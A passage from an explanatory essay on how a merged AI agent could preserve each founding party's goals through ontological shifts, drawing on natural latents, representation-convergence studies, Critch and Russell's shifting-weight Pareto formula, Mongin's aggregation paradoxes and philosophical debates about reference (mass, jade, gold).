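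A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Here X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions, including the position and speed of every molecule. Temperature is redundant because measuring either region gives almost the same estimate. It also mediates between the regions. Because molecular collisions are chaotic, someone who knows the temperature learns practically nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

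Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both of their latents mediate. They prove that Alice's guarantee holds for every latent Bob might use if and only if her own latent is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Bob's latent did not determine the value of Alice's. Alice's latent is redundant, so its value can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Someone who already knew Bob's latent could then use X₁ to find the value of Alice's, and so learn something more about X₂. This is impossible because Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, which means that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once Bob's latent is known. In the gas, any variable that explains everything the two regions have in common must therefore determine the temperature.

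The converse holds because Bob may choose a strange latent. He could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use X₂. A guarantee for every possible Bob has to cover both choices, so Alice's latent must meet the redundancy condition, which requires that X₁ alone determines it and that X₂ alone does too.

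A natural latent therefore contains as little information as any mediator can, and as much as any redundant variable can. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents. A system with little room for intermediate results will tend to keep the smallest adequate summary, and a system with unreliable inputs will tend to track information that several of them share.

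The theorem still applies when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. These errors are measured in bits; 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median result of each batch (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often). She initially considers every bias equally likely. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two medians usually differ only if the coin is close to fair. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves this bound. At 0.058 bits, someone who knew the bias could guess the median correctly at least 97% of the time.

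### What the theorem offers a party

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether their concepts will carry over into future theories. They don't discuss mergers, but a party to a merger could check its terms in the same way. The party takes Alice's place, and the merged agent's later model takes Bob's. If the party's term is a natural latent over some pair of observables, any later model that makes the same predictions about them, and fully explains how they are connected, must still determine the term.

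Suppose B, the party that values gold, has two chips cut from the same bar of pure metal. Either chip is enough to identify the metal, and once B knows the metal, the shape and scratches of one chip give no information about those of the other. The identity of the metal is therefore a natural latent over the chips. A later theory may describe the metal by the number of protons in a nucleus, but if it explains why the chips match, it must contain something that distinguishes gold from other metals.

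This guarantee would remove some of the difficulties with de Blanc's map. B can check its term using only the chips, without describing any future ontology. Each value of the new latent corresponds to exactly one value of the old term, so a case like the corridor's middle cell could not arise, and the parties would not need a rule for choosing among local optima. The merged agent could translate each party's goal through that party's own function and apply the original weights to the results.

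But a function that recovers the old term does not determine how much a new distinction should matter. Jade illustrates both this and how the conditions fail.

### When new data changes the predictions

Jadeite is denser than nephrite. Suppose again that 80% of jade is nephrite, and that each boulder contains only one mineral. A merged agent that thinks of jade as a single, variable stone might give any chip a 20% chance of being dense, whatever the other chips are like. It would then expect two chips from the same boulder to both be dense 4% of the time. Both are actually dense 20% of the time, because chips from the same boulder always match. "Jade" therefore does not mediate between the chips, and the old and new models disagree about the observables.

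The term is still partly protected, because one half of the proof requires only that the old term be redundant and that the new latent mediate. Either chip still reveals whether the boulder is jade in the old sense. The new latent, which records whether the stone is nephrite, jadeite or something else, explains why the chips match. The new latent therefore determines the old term. A party could use this by defining its term as a test on observables, which would remain usable as long as different samples gave the same answer. For jade, however, the test recovers only the old category, in which both minerals count equally, and cannot show whether A would have wanted them to.

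The agreement condition is a serious limitation, because agents often give up a theory when its predictions fail. But the condition applies only to the chosen pair of observables, so a party could choose ones that the old theory already predicted well. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity noticeably changed the predicted orbit of Mercury but barely changed the predicted fall of an apple. Even for the apple, though, the old and new predictions differ slightly, and the theorem requires exact agreement.

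Wentworth had already described this problem in 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. The post's counterexample is a channel that carries a message of a million random bits, where X₁ is the message sent and X₂ is the message received. One agent is almost sure that the channel works perfectly, but allows a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion, that it is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. The other agent has these probabilities reversed.

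The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two agents' predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system this size. Yet their natural latents have almost nothing in common. The natural latent is the entire million-bit message for the agent that trusts the channel, but it is empty for the agent that distrusts it, because in its model the two ends share nothing that needs explaining. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within roughly a billionth of a bit.

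Very little evidence can also move an agent from one position to the other. If the distrustful agent compares the first 50 bits and they all match, it should consider the two hypotheses about equally likely. The trusting agent needs to see only one mismatch to switch. If a party had valued whatever message the two ends share, its term in the compromise could vanish after a single observation.

The post suggests three solutions. Researchers could replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a stricter measure of closeness, but would lose its useful links to information theory and thermodynamics. They could assume that both agents seek latents that are natural under a single true distribution. Or they could require latents that stay stable when beliefs change. For the third, the post builds a latent by drawing a new copy of each observable from its distribution given the others. The two agents'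 latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. An addition from July 2024 proves a similar bound for other cases. The bound worsens as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

Some commenters doubted that stability is desirable. One pointed out that a paper reporting a single clever experiment can, and should, change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity. The same commenter thought a realistic agent would keep a separate ontology for each hypothesis and assign probabilities to them, as people do with incompatible theories. These are reasonable defences of natural latents as an account of how minds form concepts, but they are less useful to a party, because a small discovery that rightly changes the agent's concepts can still ruin the party's bargain. Keeping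 both ontologies would at least let the merged agent evaluate the party's goal under each and shift gradually from one to the other as evidence accumulates.

### When there is no natural latent

Two observables may have no natural latent. Redundancy requires that either X₁ or X₂ alone determine the latent with certainty, and mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent given the latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects these requirements to two older ideas in information theory. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two observers can extract, each from their own data, and be certain to agree on. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information it takes to explain everything the two sets of data have in common. An exact natural latent exists only if these two amounts are equal.

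Even slight noise makes the information that two observers can both extract with certainty less than the information their observations share. Suppose one observer sees a fair coin toss, X₁, and the other sees an exact copy, X₂. Both can extract the same 1 bit. If there is a 1% chance that a new toss replaces the copy, they can extract no common information with certainty, although X₁ and X₂ still have 0.955 bits of mutual information. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so in practice parties would have to rely on approximate natural latents.

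A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how good the approximation can be when the observables follow a joint normal distribution. If the latent has to explain everything that two nearly identical views have in common, each view alone leaves at least about half a bit of uncertainty about the latent. This uncertainty disappears only if the views are identical. If both conditions can have small errors, the best balance is about a fifth of a bit of error in each. The same half-bit appears when two people roll a die of unknown bias. However many rolls one person has seen, adding the same number from the other halves the variance of the estimate, which is a gain of half a bit of information.

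The remainder in the die example therefore concerns the last digits of an estimate. It would matter little to a party whose utility rises smoothly with the quantity, but it could determine the whole outcome for a party with a sharp threshold, such as Dai's AI with its 60% target for paperclips. The calculations also allow latents that contain some randomness of their own. It is still unknown whether latents without any randomness can always do about as well, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered a $500 prize for an answer.

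### Whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

The theorem does not show how many of the concepts agents use are natural latents. Wentworth acknowledges in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) that a neural network and a human could in principle have totally different ontologies, with no faithful mapping between them. He does not expect this, because the structure that researchers have found inside networks does not look wholly alien. Wentworth and Lorell also note that babies learn words from only a handful of examples, so babies must already have narrowed down what a word could plausibly mean.

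The best-known evidence from AI comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. To test this, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score was the proportion of neighbours the two lists shared. More capable language models had higher scores.

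Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity give large networks higher scores simply because of their size. Wide networks look alike by chance when there are few samples, and deep ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the samples, so that images no longer went with their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that compares whole representations, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far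 apart those things are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is substantial. Among only 1,024 items, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs that both used images, or both used text, still agreed in the larger collection. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between agreement and capability levels off in recent language models.

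Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that comparisons of local and global similarity mix up two differences, because global measures cover a larger scale and also compare numerical distances, whereas local ones compare only which items are related. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the similarity between language models' representations was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 after it, on a scale where 1 means identical. Systems that take in a question in similar ways may therefore process it quite differently.

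Agreement on broad categories would somewhat reassure a party that values gold and fears the merged agent will lose the concept altogether. It helps less with jade, where the dispute is about a boundary inside a category.

Any agreement between the models may also come from their shared data. They learn from photographs people chose to take and texts people chose to write, mostly about objects of a size that people can see and handle. They could therefore be converging on the way humans describe the world rather than on the world itself. A system that learned only from simulations of quantum physics or of galaxies might form concepts with no counterpart in these models. Convergence is still informative, because a merged agent that keeps learning from human sources may well keep human concepts. But an ontological shift is most likely when an agent gets a new kind of data, and comparing models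 with similar training provides little evidence about that case.

In a simple gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the moving molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. The theorem allows for this because it requires only that each model determine the temperature of the system in question. But it also assumes that both agents divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Agents with different instruments or interests might divide it differently, and then the theorem would not apply.

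### Gold and wellbeing

The history of science offers evidence over a longer period. McAllister's *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences* (2026) examines cases in which scientists adopted a radically different ontology but kept studying the same things. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a compass needle. André-Marie Ampère explained the effect with a law of force, Michael Faraday with fields, and physicists fully absorbed it into Maxwell's theory only in the 1880s. Throughout, anyone with a battery and a compass could reproduce the effect. Doctors likewise kept tracking the same diseases when they stopped blaming bad air and started blaming germs. According to McAllister, natural scientists can replace their basic categories because they can identify a phenomenon by observation and experiment before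 they can explain it.

McAllister argues that this is impossible in the human sciences. Washing someone, cutting their hair and giving them a gift may amount to a rite of passage, but only because of what the actions mean to the people involved. If a new theory dropped those meanings, researchers could no longer tell which events were rites. McAllister calls this dependence a "hermeneutic tether". Scholars can reinterpret human life in terms of different meanings, as Freud did by adding unconscious wishes to conscious ones, but if they abandon meanings altogether, they end up studying something else.

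Behaviourism looks like a counterexample, because in 1913 John Watson proposed that psychologists eliminate mental states and study only stimuli and responses. McAllister replies that psychologists later had to bring back beliefs and intentions. Neuroscientists who study religious experience also depend on people's reports to know which experiences are religious. McAllister thinks that when economists and experimental psychologists measure and predict, they have usually switched to a different object, such as regularities in behaviour. This last reply makes the thesis hard to test, because no discovery could refute it if every successful replacement counts as a change of subject.

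The stability McAllister finds in the natural sciences also belongs to phenomena rather than to the entities scientists propose to explain them. Chemists could still identify burning after they gave up phlogiston, the substance they had used to explain it. Even a term for a measurable quantity may have no single counterpart in a later theory, as the philosopher Hartry Field argued about Newton's "mass". A party to the compromise would therefore be safer with a term for something people can repeatedly identify than with a term for a theory's explanation of it.

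Gold is such a term. Assayers could identify it long before anyone knew about protons, and different samples from a pure bar give the same result. Wellbeing has no comparable test. Suppose a person's own report of their wellbeing and a friend's judgement of it are each positive half the time and disagree 10% of the time. By the calculation in *Two Classical Answers*, the two share about 0.53 bits of information, but there is nothing both observers could extract with certainty. The simplest latent that explains their agreement needs about 0.87 bits. Wellbeing as measured by these two signs is therefore not an exact natural latent, so a party that values it lacks the guarantee that B has for gold.

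If McAllister is right, discoveries about what a substance is made of don't threaten the concept of wellbeing, which should remain recognisable for as long as the merged agent describes people in terms of their feelings and reasons. But the agent might come to prefer a model without those terms and start using the word "wellbeing" for something easier to measure, such as a pattern of brain activity. A commenter in *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* had a similar worry, writing that if future decision-makers concluded that happiness is not real, they would merely have chosen models of humans that leave it out. The commenter did not want to be modelled that way. Besides a weight in the compromise, a party that cares about wellbeing might therefore require the merged agent to keep a model in which people have feelings and reasons, and to use that model to judge how well the party's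 goal is being met.

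## The view that each party's goals should be judged by its own model of the world

A merged agent that keeps an old model for the sake of one party could do the same for all of them. It would judge each party's goals in the concepts that party brought to the merger, and would never have to translate anything. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if the parties are to get the best deal available, judged by their own beliefs, such an agent must shift influence towards the party whose model better predicts what the agent observes.

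### A merger without a shared ontology

In Critch and Russell's setup, two parties build an agent that will act for both over a fixed number of steps. Each party describes the agent's task in its own terms, listing the possible states of the world, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. Its utility function assigns values to whole sequences of its own states. The two descriptions must share only the available actions, the possible observations and the number of steps. De Blanc also held actions and signals fixed but needed a map between the two sets of states, which Critch and Russell do not. The agent can work for both parties even if one party's states involve phlogiston and the other's involve oxygen.

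A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering the other's. Each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs, whereas Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties have the same beliefs.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some initial weights, it always chooses the action x that maximises the following sum. Here o stands for everything the agent has observed so far and a for the actions it has taken:

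w_A · P_A(o | a) · E_A[U_A | o, a, x] + w_B · P_B(o | a) · E_B[U_B | o, a, x]

The first factor, w_A, is the fixed weight that party A negotiated. The second, P_A(o | a), is the probability that A's model assigned in advance to the agent's observations, given its actions. The third is the utility that A would expect from action x after updating its own beliefs on the history. Influence shifts because of the second factor. Both parties' probabilities shrink as observations accumulate, since any long sequence is improbable, but the better predictor's probability shrinks more slowly, so that party gains influence. If the parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

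The proof uses the fact that the agent can choose at random between policies before it starts, which makes the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex region, one without dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a region maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations. Every Pareto-optimal policy gives a point on that edge, so it maximises such a sum too.

Critch and Russell then imagine a coin that lands on A with probability w_A and on B with probability w_B. Whichever party it lands on, the world works as that party's model describes, and that party's utility function is the right one to pursue. The agent never sees the coin. Its expected utility in this combined problem equals the weighted sum, so an agent can serve both parties by solving this one problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on A is proportional to w_A · P_A(o | a), and the formula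 follows.

The coin is a fiction that links what the world is like to what is worth pursuing. Critch (2017) acknowledges in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that philosophers often regard this link as a category mistake, and suggests that people who feel they are discovering moral truths by observing the world may be doing something similar. The more natural interpretation is that the parties have made a bet.

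### The cake example

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Before they see it, they can tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

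The formula produces this policy from equal initial weights. If the cake is red, the middle factor is 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5. Splitting it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5.

A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. The whole cake is worth 30r if Alice gets it and 30(1 − r) if Bob does, while a split is always worth 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is in between, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob are worth the same, so the robot could choose between them by colour. But Alice would still never get more than half, so she could not expect more than 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3.

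The extra utility exists only because Alice and Bob disagree. The bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while a split gives them 40 in total. Anyone with a single opinion about the colour, whatever it was, would expect the bet to lower the total.

### Why a single set of beliefs will not do

Philippe Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995) had already shown that disagreement between the parties makes compromise difficult for any agent with a single set of beliefs. The paper considers an observer who combines several people's preferences, maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences. If the people's probabilities or utilities differ enough, the observer must in some way defer to one person as a dictator, and under the strongest unanimity condition such an observer is generally impossible.

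Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers two people who assign different probabilities and whose utility functions are not just rescaled or inverted copies of each other. If the observer must prefer whatever both of them strictly prefer, it has to adopt both the probabilities and the utilities of one person. If it must also side with one person whenever the other is indifferent, it cannot meet both requirements.

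Allowing vaguer beliefs does not help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people entertain many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. A planner who respects unanimity must still give somebody a weight of zero unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible, even if people differ only slightly about which distributions those are.

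Critch and Russell's agent maximises expected utility in the combined problem and ignores neither party, which seems to contradict these results. However, Mongin's theorem assumes that the utility of an outcome does not depend on which state of the world is actual, and Mongin shows that the paradox disappears without this assumption. The imaginary coin violates it, because half a cake for Alice has value only if the coin landed on Alice. Mongin considered this solution too easy, because if an agent's utilities can vary freely with the state, its choices do not determine its probabilities. The criticism has some force here, since the merged agent's central belief is about an imaginary coin.

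Another option is to stop deferring to unanimous preferences. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) imagines a poor country that might get a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward, and the rest want it because they expect a little convenience and no threat to their traditions. Mongin argues that their agreement carries no moral weight because their reasons conflict. The bet on the cake is also an agreement reached for conflicting reasons.

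However, Mongin's argument concerns what an impartial observer should recommend. Parties to a merger want terms that both will sign, and Alice and Bob would both sign the bet. The argument matters more to a party that cares how the merger looks after the agent has seen the cake.

### What a better ontology is worth

Critch and Russell do not discuss ontological shifts, but their formula implies that if two parties have different ontologies, the one whose ontology predicted better gains influence over everything the agent does. For example, if A's model gave each of ten observations a probability of 0.9 and B's gave each 0.5, weights that started equal would end up at a ratio of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, in A's favor.

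A model that is right to be 90% confident will usually do a little worse, because it should expect one miss in ten. With nine hits and one miss, the ratio is about 40 to 1. On average, the logarithm of the ratio moves towards the correct model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which de Blanc also used to compare ontologies. Each party believes that its own model is correct, so each expects to gain from the arrangement.

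Judging each party's goals by its own model can have perverse results in the jade example. Suppose party A, which values jade, still treats each chip's density as independent of the others, as in the earlier example. Party B, which values only gold, knows that each boulder is either dense or light throughout. Both expect 20% of chips to be dense. The merged agent tests two chips from each of ten boulders and finds that two boulders are dense and eight are light.

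| Result for one boulder | Probability in A's model | Probability in B's model | Factor in B's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chips dense | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Both chips light | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0 | B loses everything |

Equal weights become 5² × 1.25⁸, or about 149 to 1 in B's favour. If each party's utility is the logarithm of the tonnage of its stone, and both stones are equally easy to mine, the share of effort that goes to jade falls from half to less than 1%. A had good reason to accept these terms beforehand, because it saw a 98% chance that at least one pair of chips would differ, which would have given it complete control. A loses nearly everything to B because it was wrong about jade, which B doesn't care about.

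If A and B had started with the same beliefs about minerals, the weights would not have moved, and the agent could not have used the formula to work out what A's goal meant after discovering the two minerals. Shifting the weights settles disagreements between the parties' models, so it does not help when both models make the same mistake.

### When both models are wrong

The formula compares the parties' models only with each other, so a party with a bad model can still gain far more weight than the other. If A's model gives each observation a probability of 1% and B's gives 0.1%, ten observations multiply A's relative weight by ten billion. An ontological shift may well produce this situation, since neither party may have imagined the new ontology.

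The parties can protect themselves by giving some probability to hypotheses they doubt. If A assigns a prior probability of 1% to a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as B's model, the probability A assigns to any observation is at least 1% of the probability B assigns. So if the parties start with equal weights, B's weight can never exceed 100 times A's. A's beliefs will also shift toward the better hypothesis as evidence comes in. But A's utility function has to cover the states in that hypothesis, so A must decide beforehand what its goal would mean in B's ontology. The method was supposed to avoid this translation, which is impossible for an ontology that nobody has thought of yet.

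If a party has not done this, its remaining influence will be used according to a discredited model. The agent might fill jars with what A's model identifies as phlogiston, which does not exist. A's beliefs do respond to the evidence as far as its model allows, and the worse the model, the fewer resources the agent devotes to A's goals. This limits the waste from B's point of view but does not help A, which would have been better off if the agent had used the same resources for the nearest real equivalent. The policy is still Pareto-optimal, because the definition measures A's benefit only by what A expected when it signed.

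The agent may also observe things the parties did not provide for. The theorem requires a fixed set of possible observations, and a new instrument adds to that set. De Blanc left the same problem open. The parties could define observations as raw signals, such as every pattern of bits that a socket can carry, but they would then need probabilities for the readings of instruments that do not exist yet. Those probabilities would be little more than guesses, yet they could determine who controls the agent.

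### What the parties must know about each other

Critch and Russell make an assumption they call critical, that each party knows what the other believes, has taken this into account, and still disagrees. An example from Mongin shows what can go wrong without it. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

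A merged agent that consulted each party's model separately would act on the one conclusion that their combined evidence rules out. The parties should therefore pool what they know before they merge, but they may want something in return. Critch suggests that one party might accept a lower weight in exchange for the other's information, and leaves the design of such a trade to future work.

The parties may also lie about their beliefs. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted a later version of the work, thought the moving weights would prevent this, since a party benefits from submitting a model that predicts well. Critch was less confident, and the cake example supports that doubt. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe there is a 90% chance of a red cake. If both are honest, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. Now suppose Alice claims the chance is only 60%. If the cake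 is red, her share of the weight is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, and the robot still splits it. If it is green, her share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and she gets it all. By their true beliefs, the lie raises Alice's expected utility to 21 and lowers Bob's to 18.

The assumption that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge rules out such a lie. Parties that can inspect each other's code might come close to meeting this assumption, but another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that real parties could state their beliefs precisely enough even if they wanted to.

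### After the bets are settled

Critch and Russell hope that openly treating contracts as bets could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract" once they know who has won. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell examined the losing side's view. They put an agent on a grid with two goals. Party 1 wanted it to reach the first goal and believed its moves always succeed. Party 2 wanted it to reach the second and believed the ground is slippery, so that one move in five goes astray.

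When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for party 2's goal. Each successful move multiplied party 1's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight in a row, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards party 1's goal. On slippery ground, the first move went astray. This was impossible under party 1's model, so party 1's weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

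The researchers then ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate the reward the losing party would expect from then on if it still believed its own model. Party 2's expected reward fell sharply when the agent turned, and party 1's collapsed at the first slip. Desai and colleagues note that parties in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The sudden drop to zero is a particular danger in an ontological shift, because ontologies often rule things out altogether. Suppose a party is certain that burning makes things lighter by releasing phlogiston. It would lose all its influence the first time the agent burned a piece of magnesium and found that the ash weighed more than the metal.

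In a complete merger, the losers no longer exist, so they cannot withdraw. The merged agent has no reason to reopen the deal for them, because its policy remains the best solution to the combined problem at every step. The difficulty arises during negotiations, when a party that foresees a possible ratio of 357 to 1 may refuse to sign. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. Pareto optimality does not guarantee fairness. As Critch observes, a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other satisfies it, and the theorem does not ensure that either party does better than it would have alone.

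The parties could agree on a minimum weight. If neither Alice's nor Bob's weight could fall below 0.35, the robot would always split the cake. Each would be sure of getting 20 but, by their own calculation, would give up an expected 7. That could be a reasonable trade for parties whose ontologies might fail completely.

### Anchoring the agent to its original ontology

A simpler proposal leaves the weights unchanged and requires the merged agent to always assign value using the concepts in its original ontology. The agent may still build any models it needs to make predictions. Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that people already do something like this, keeping their everyday ontology and values and adding rules of thumb for using physics in a few situations where it helps.

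If the agent predicts with a new model and evaluates with the old one, the parties again need a map between the two. The alternative is to state both its predictions and its goals in the original ontology. There is a good argument that such an agent would never have the kind of ontological crisis de Blanc described, because it can only consider hypotheses in the old terms and so cannot abandon its ontology. When the evidence stops fitting, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to model the evidence in those terms. Its utility function still applies, but perhaps no longer to the things its designers had in mind.

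*Ontology identification*, an essay on how to specify an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, imagines an AI with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, as in physics before the discovery of the nucleus. The AI's utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to maximise the diamond in the universe outside that computer. The essay points out that this AI behaves exactly like one that believes in quantum physics but cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, and so places no value on real diamonds.

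Anchoring a merged agent in this way would keep the official weights fixed, but one party might lose more than the other. Suppose A wants diamonds and B wants a certain picture to appear on the agent's camera. After the quantum experiments, the agent has little idea how to affect the amount of diamond outside the supposed computer, but it can control the picture as easily as before, so it would probably put most of its effort into B's goal.

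Critch and Russell's agent is also anchored, separately for each party, because each party's list of states is fixed from the start. If A's list allows for a simulating computer, A's model may still predict well enough to keep much of its influence. That influence would then go toward pursuing diamonds in a universe that does not exist.

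## The view that old wording does not settle the matter, so bargains should depend on it less

A merged agent can find the correct reading of an old term only if there is one, and some philosophers think there often isn't. A word's past use, however long and successful, may fit two things in a new theory equally well. In that case, the merged agent can't discover what the bargain requires by doing more research. The parties would then do better to agree on terms that need less interpretation.

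### Words that fit two things

Hartry Field made the case from physics in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Relativity contains two quantities that could be what Newton called mass. A body's proper mass is its mass at rest, and it is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass grows with its speed, and at 60% of the speed of light it is 25% larger than the proper mass. Newton took mass to be the same for all observers, which is true only of proper mass. He also took momentum to be mass times velocity, which in relativity is true only of relativistic mass. Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to both quantities, and he rejected the ideas that it referred to only one of them or to nothing.

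Field also gave a rule for judging what Newton said. As Schloeder explains in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* (2025), a simple statement about mass is true under this rule only if it holds for both quantities. Field didn't apply the rule to goals, but it is easy to do so. Suppose a party wants as much mass as possible. A body of 1.1 kg at rest is better than one of 1 kg at rest, because it has more of both quantities. But if the 1 kg body moves at 60% of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. The 1.1 kg body then has more proper mass and the moving body has more relativistic mass, so the old goal doesn't rank them. The party's preferences are no longer complete, so it has no single utility function for the merged agent to put into the weighted sum. Someone has to fill the gap, and the old wording doesn't determine how.

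Not everyone accepts that "mass" was indeterminate. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, disputes that the word changed its reference, and notes that physicists treat Newton's mechanics as a limiting case of Einstein's. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, grants that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally leave their reference open. Field's claim is modest, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with arguments that reference is indeterminate in general. Even if such cases are rare, a party to a merger has to worry that one of its terms is among them. The limiting case is little reassurance either, because the two quantities agree only at low speeds, and a powerful agent may have reasons to leave that range.

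### The reply that samples fix the reference

The best-known reply comes from the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, people name a kind of thing by pointing to samples of it, and the name then covers everything with the same underlying makeup, whether or not anyone knows what that is. "Gold" therefore referred to the element with 79 protons long before anyone had heard of protons, and people who applied the word to fool's gold were wrong. If this is right, a merged agent that learns of the two minerals should find out which one party A's samples of jade consisted of. The answer might surprise A, but the agent would be discovering what A's word already referred to rather than choosing a new meaning for it.

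One difficulty is that any sample belongs to many kinds. A nephrite pebble is also a silicate, a stone and a green object, so some causal theorists add a little description. In a version by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, which Schloeder quotes, speakers associate a term with samples, foils (things it does not apply to) and some familiar properties. The term refers to whatever inner constitution helps cause those properties in every sample and is absent from every foil.

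LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, accepts a causal theory of reference but denies that it makes reference stable. Biologists name a new species by depositing a specimen and declaring that the name belongs to its species, which rules out "dinosaur" and "big thing" as readings of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. But researchers often find that the samples belong to several plausible candidate kinds, even at the specified level. LaPorte argues that when researchers pick one, they are refining the word's meaning, not reporting what it had always meant.

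Jade is one of LaPorte's main examples. Putnam had claimed that the Chinese word covered both nephrite and jadeite from the start, because people had applied it to samples of both. According to Levy's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte found that the word had applied only to nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite arrived, carvers who knew nephrite well saw at once that it was a different stone. On the usual causal theory, they should have refused to call it jade. Instead, after a period of debate, they extended the word to it, and LaPorte thinks either choice would have been correct. People have made both choices with gem names, extending "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones with basically the same structure but keeping "ruby" for red stones.

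Levy was not fully convinced. People also call koalas bears without believing that they are bears, and the Chinese sometimes distinguished the two kinds of jade. The wider usage may therefore have been loose talk that did not change what the word referred to. A merged agent that used A's past speech as evidence would face the same doubt, because it would need to know which of A's uses were careful. According to another review of the book, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such histories follow no consistent policy. Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, but made no similar effort to change what people call jade.

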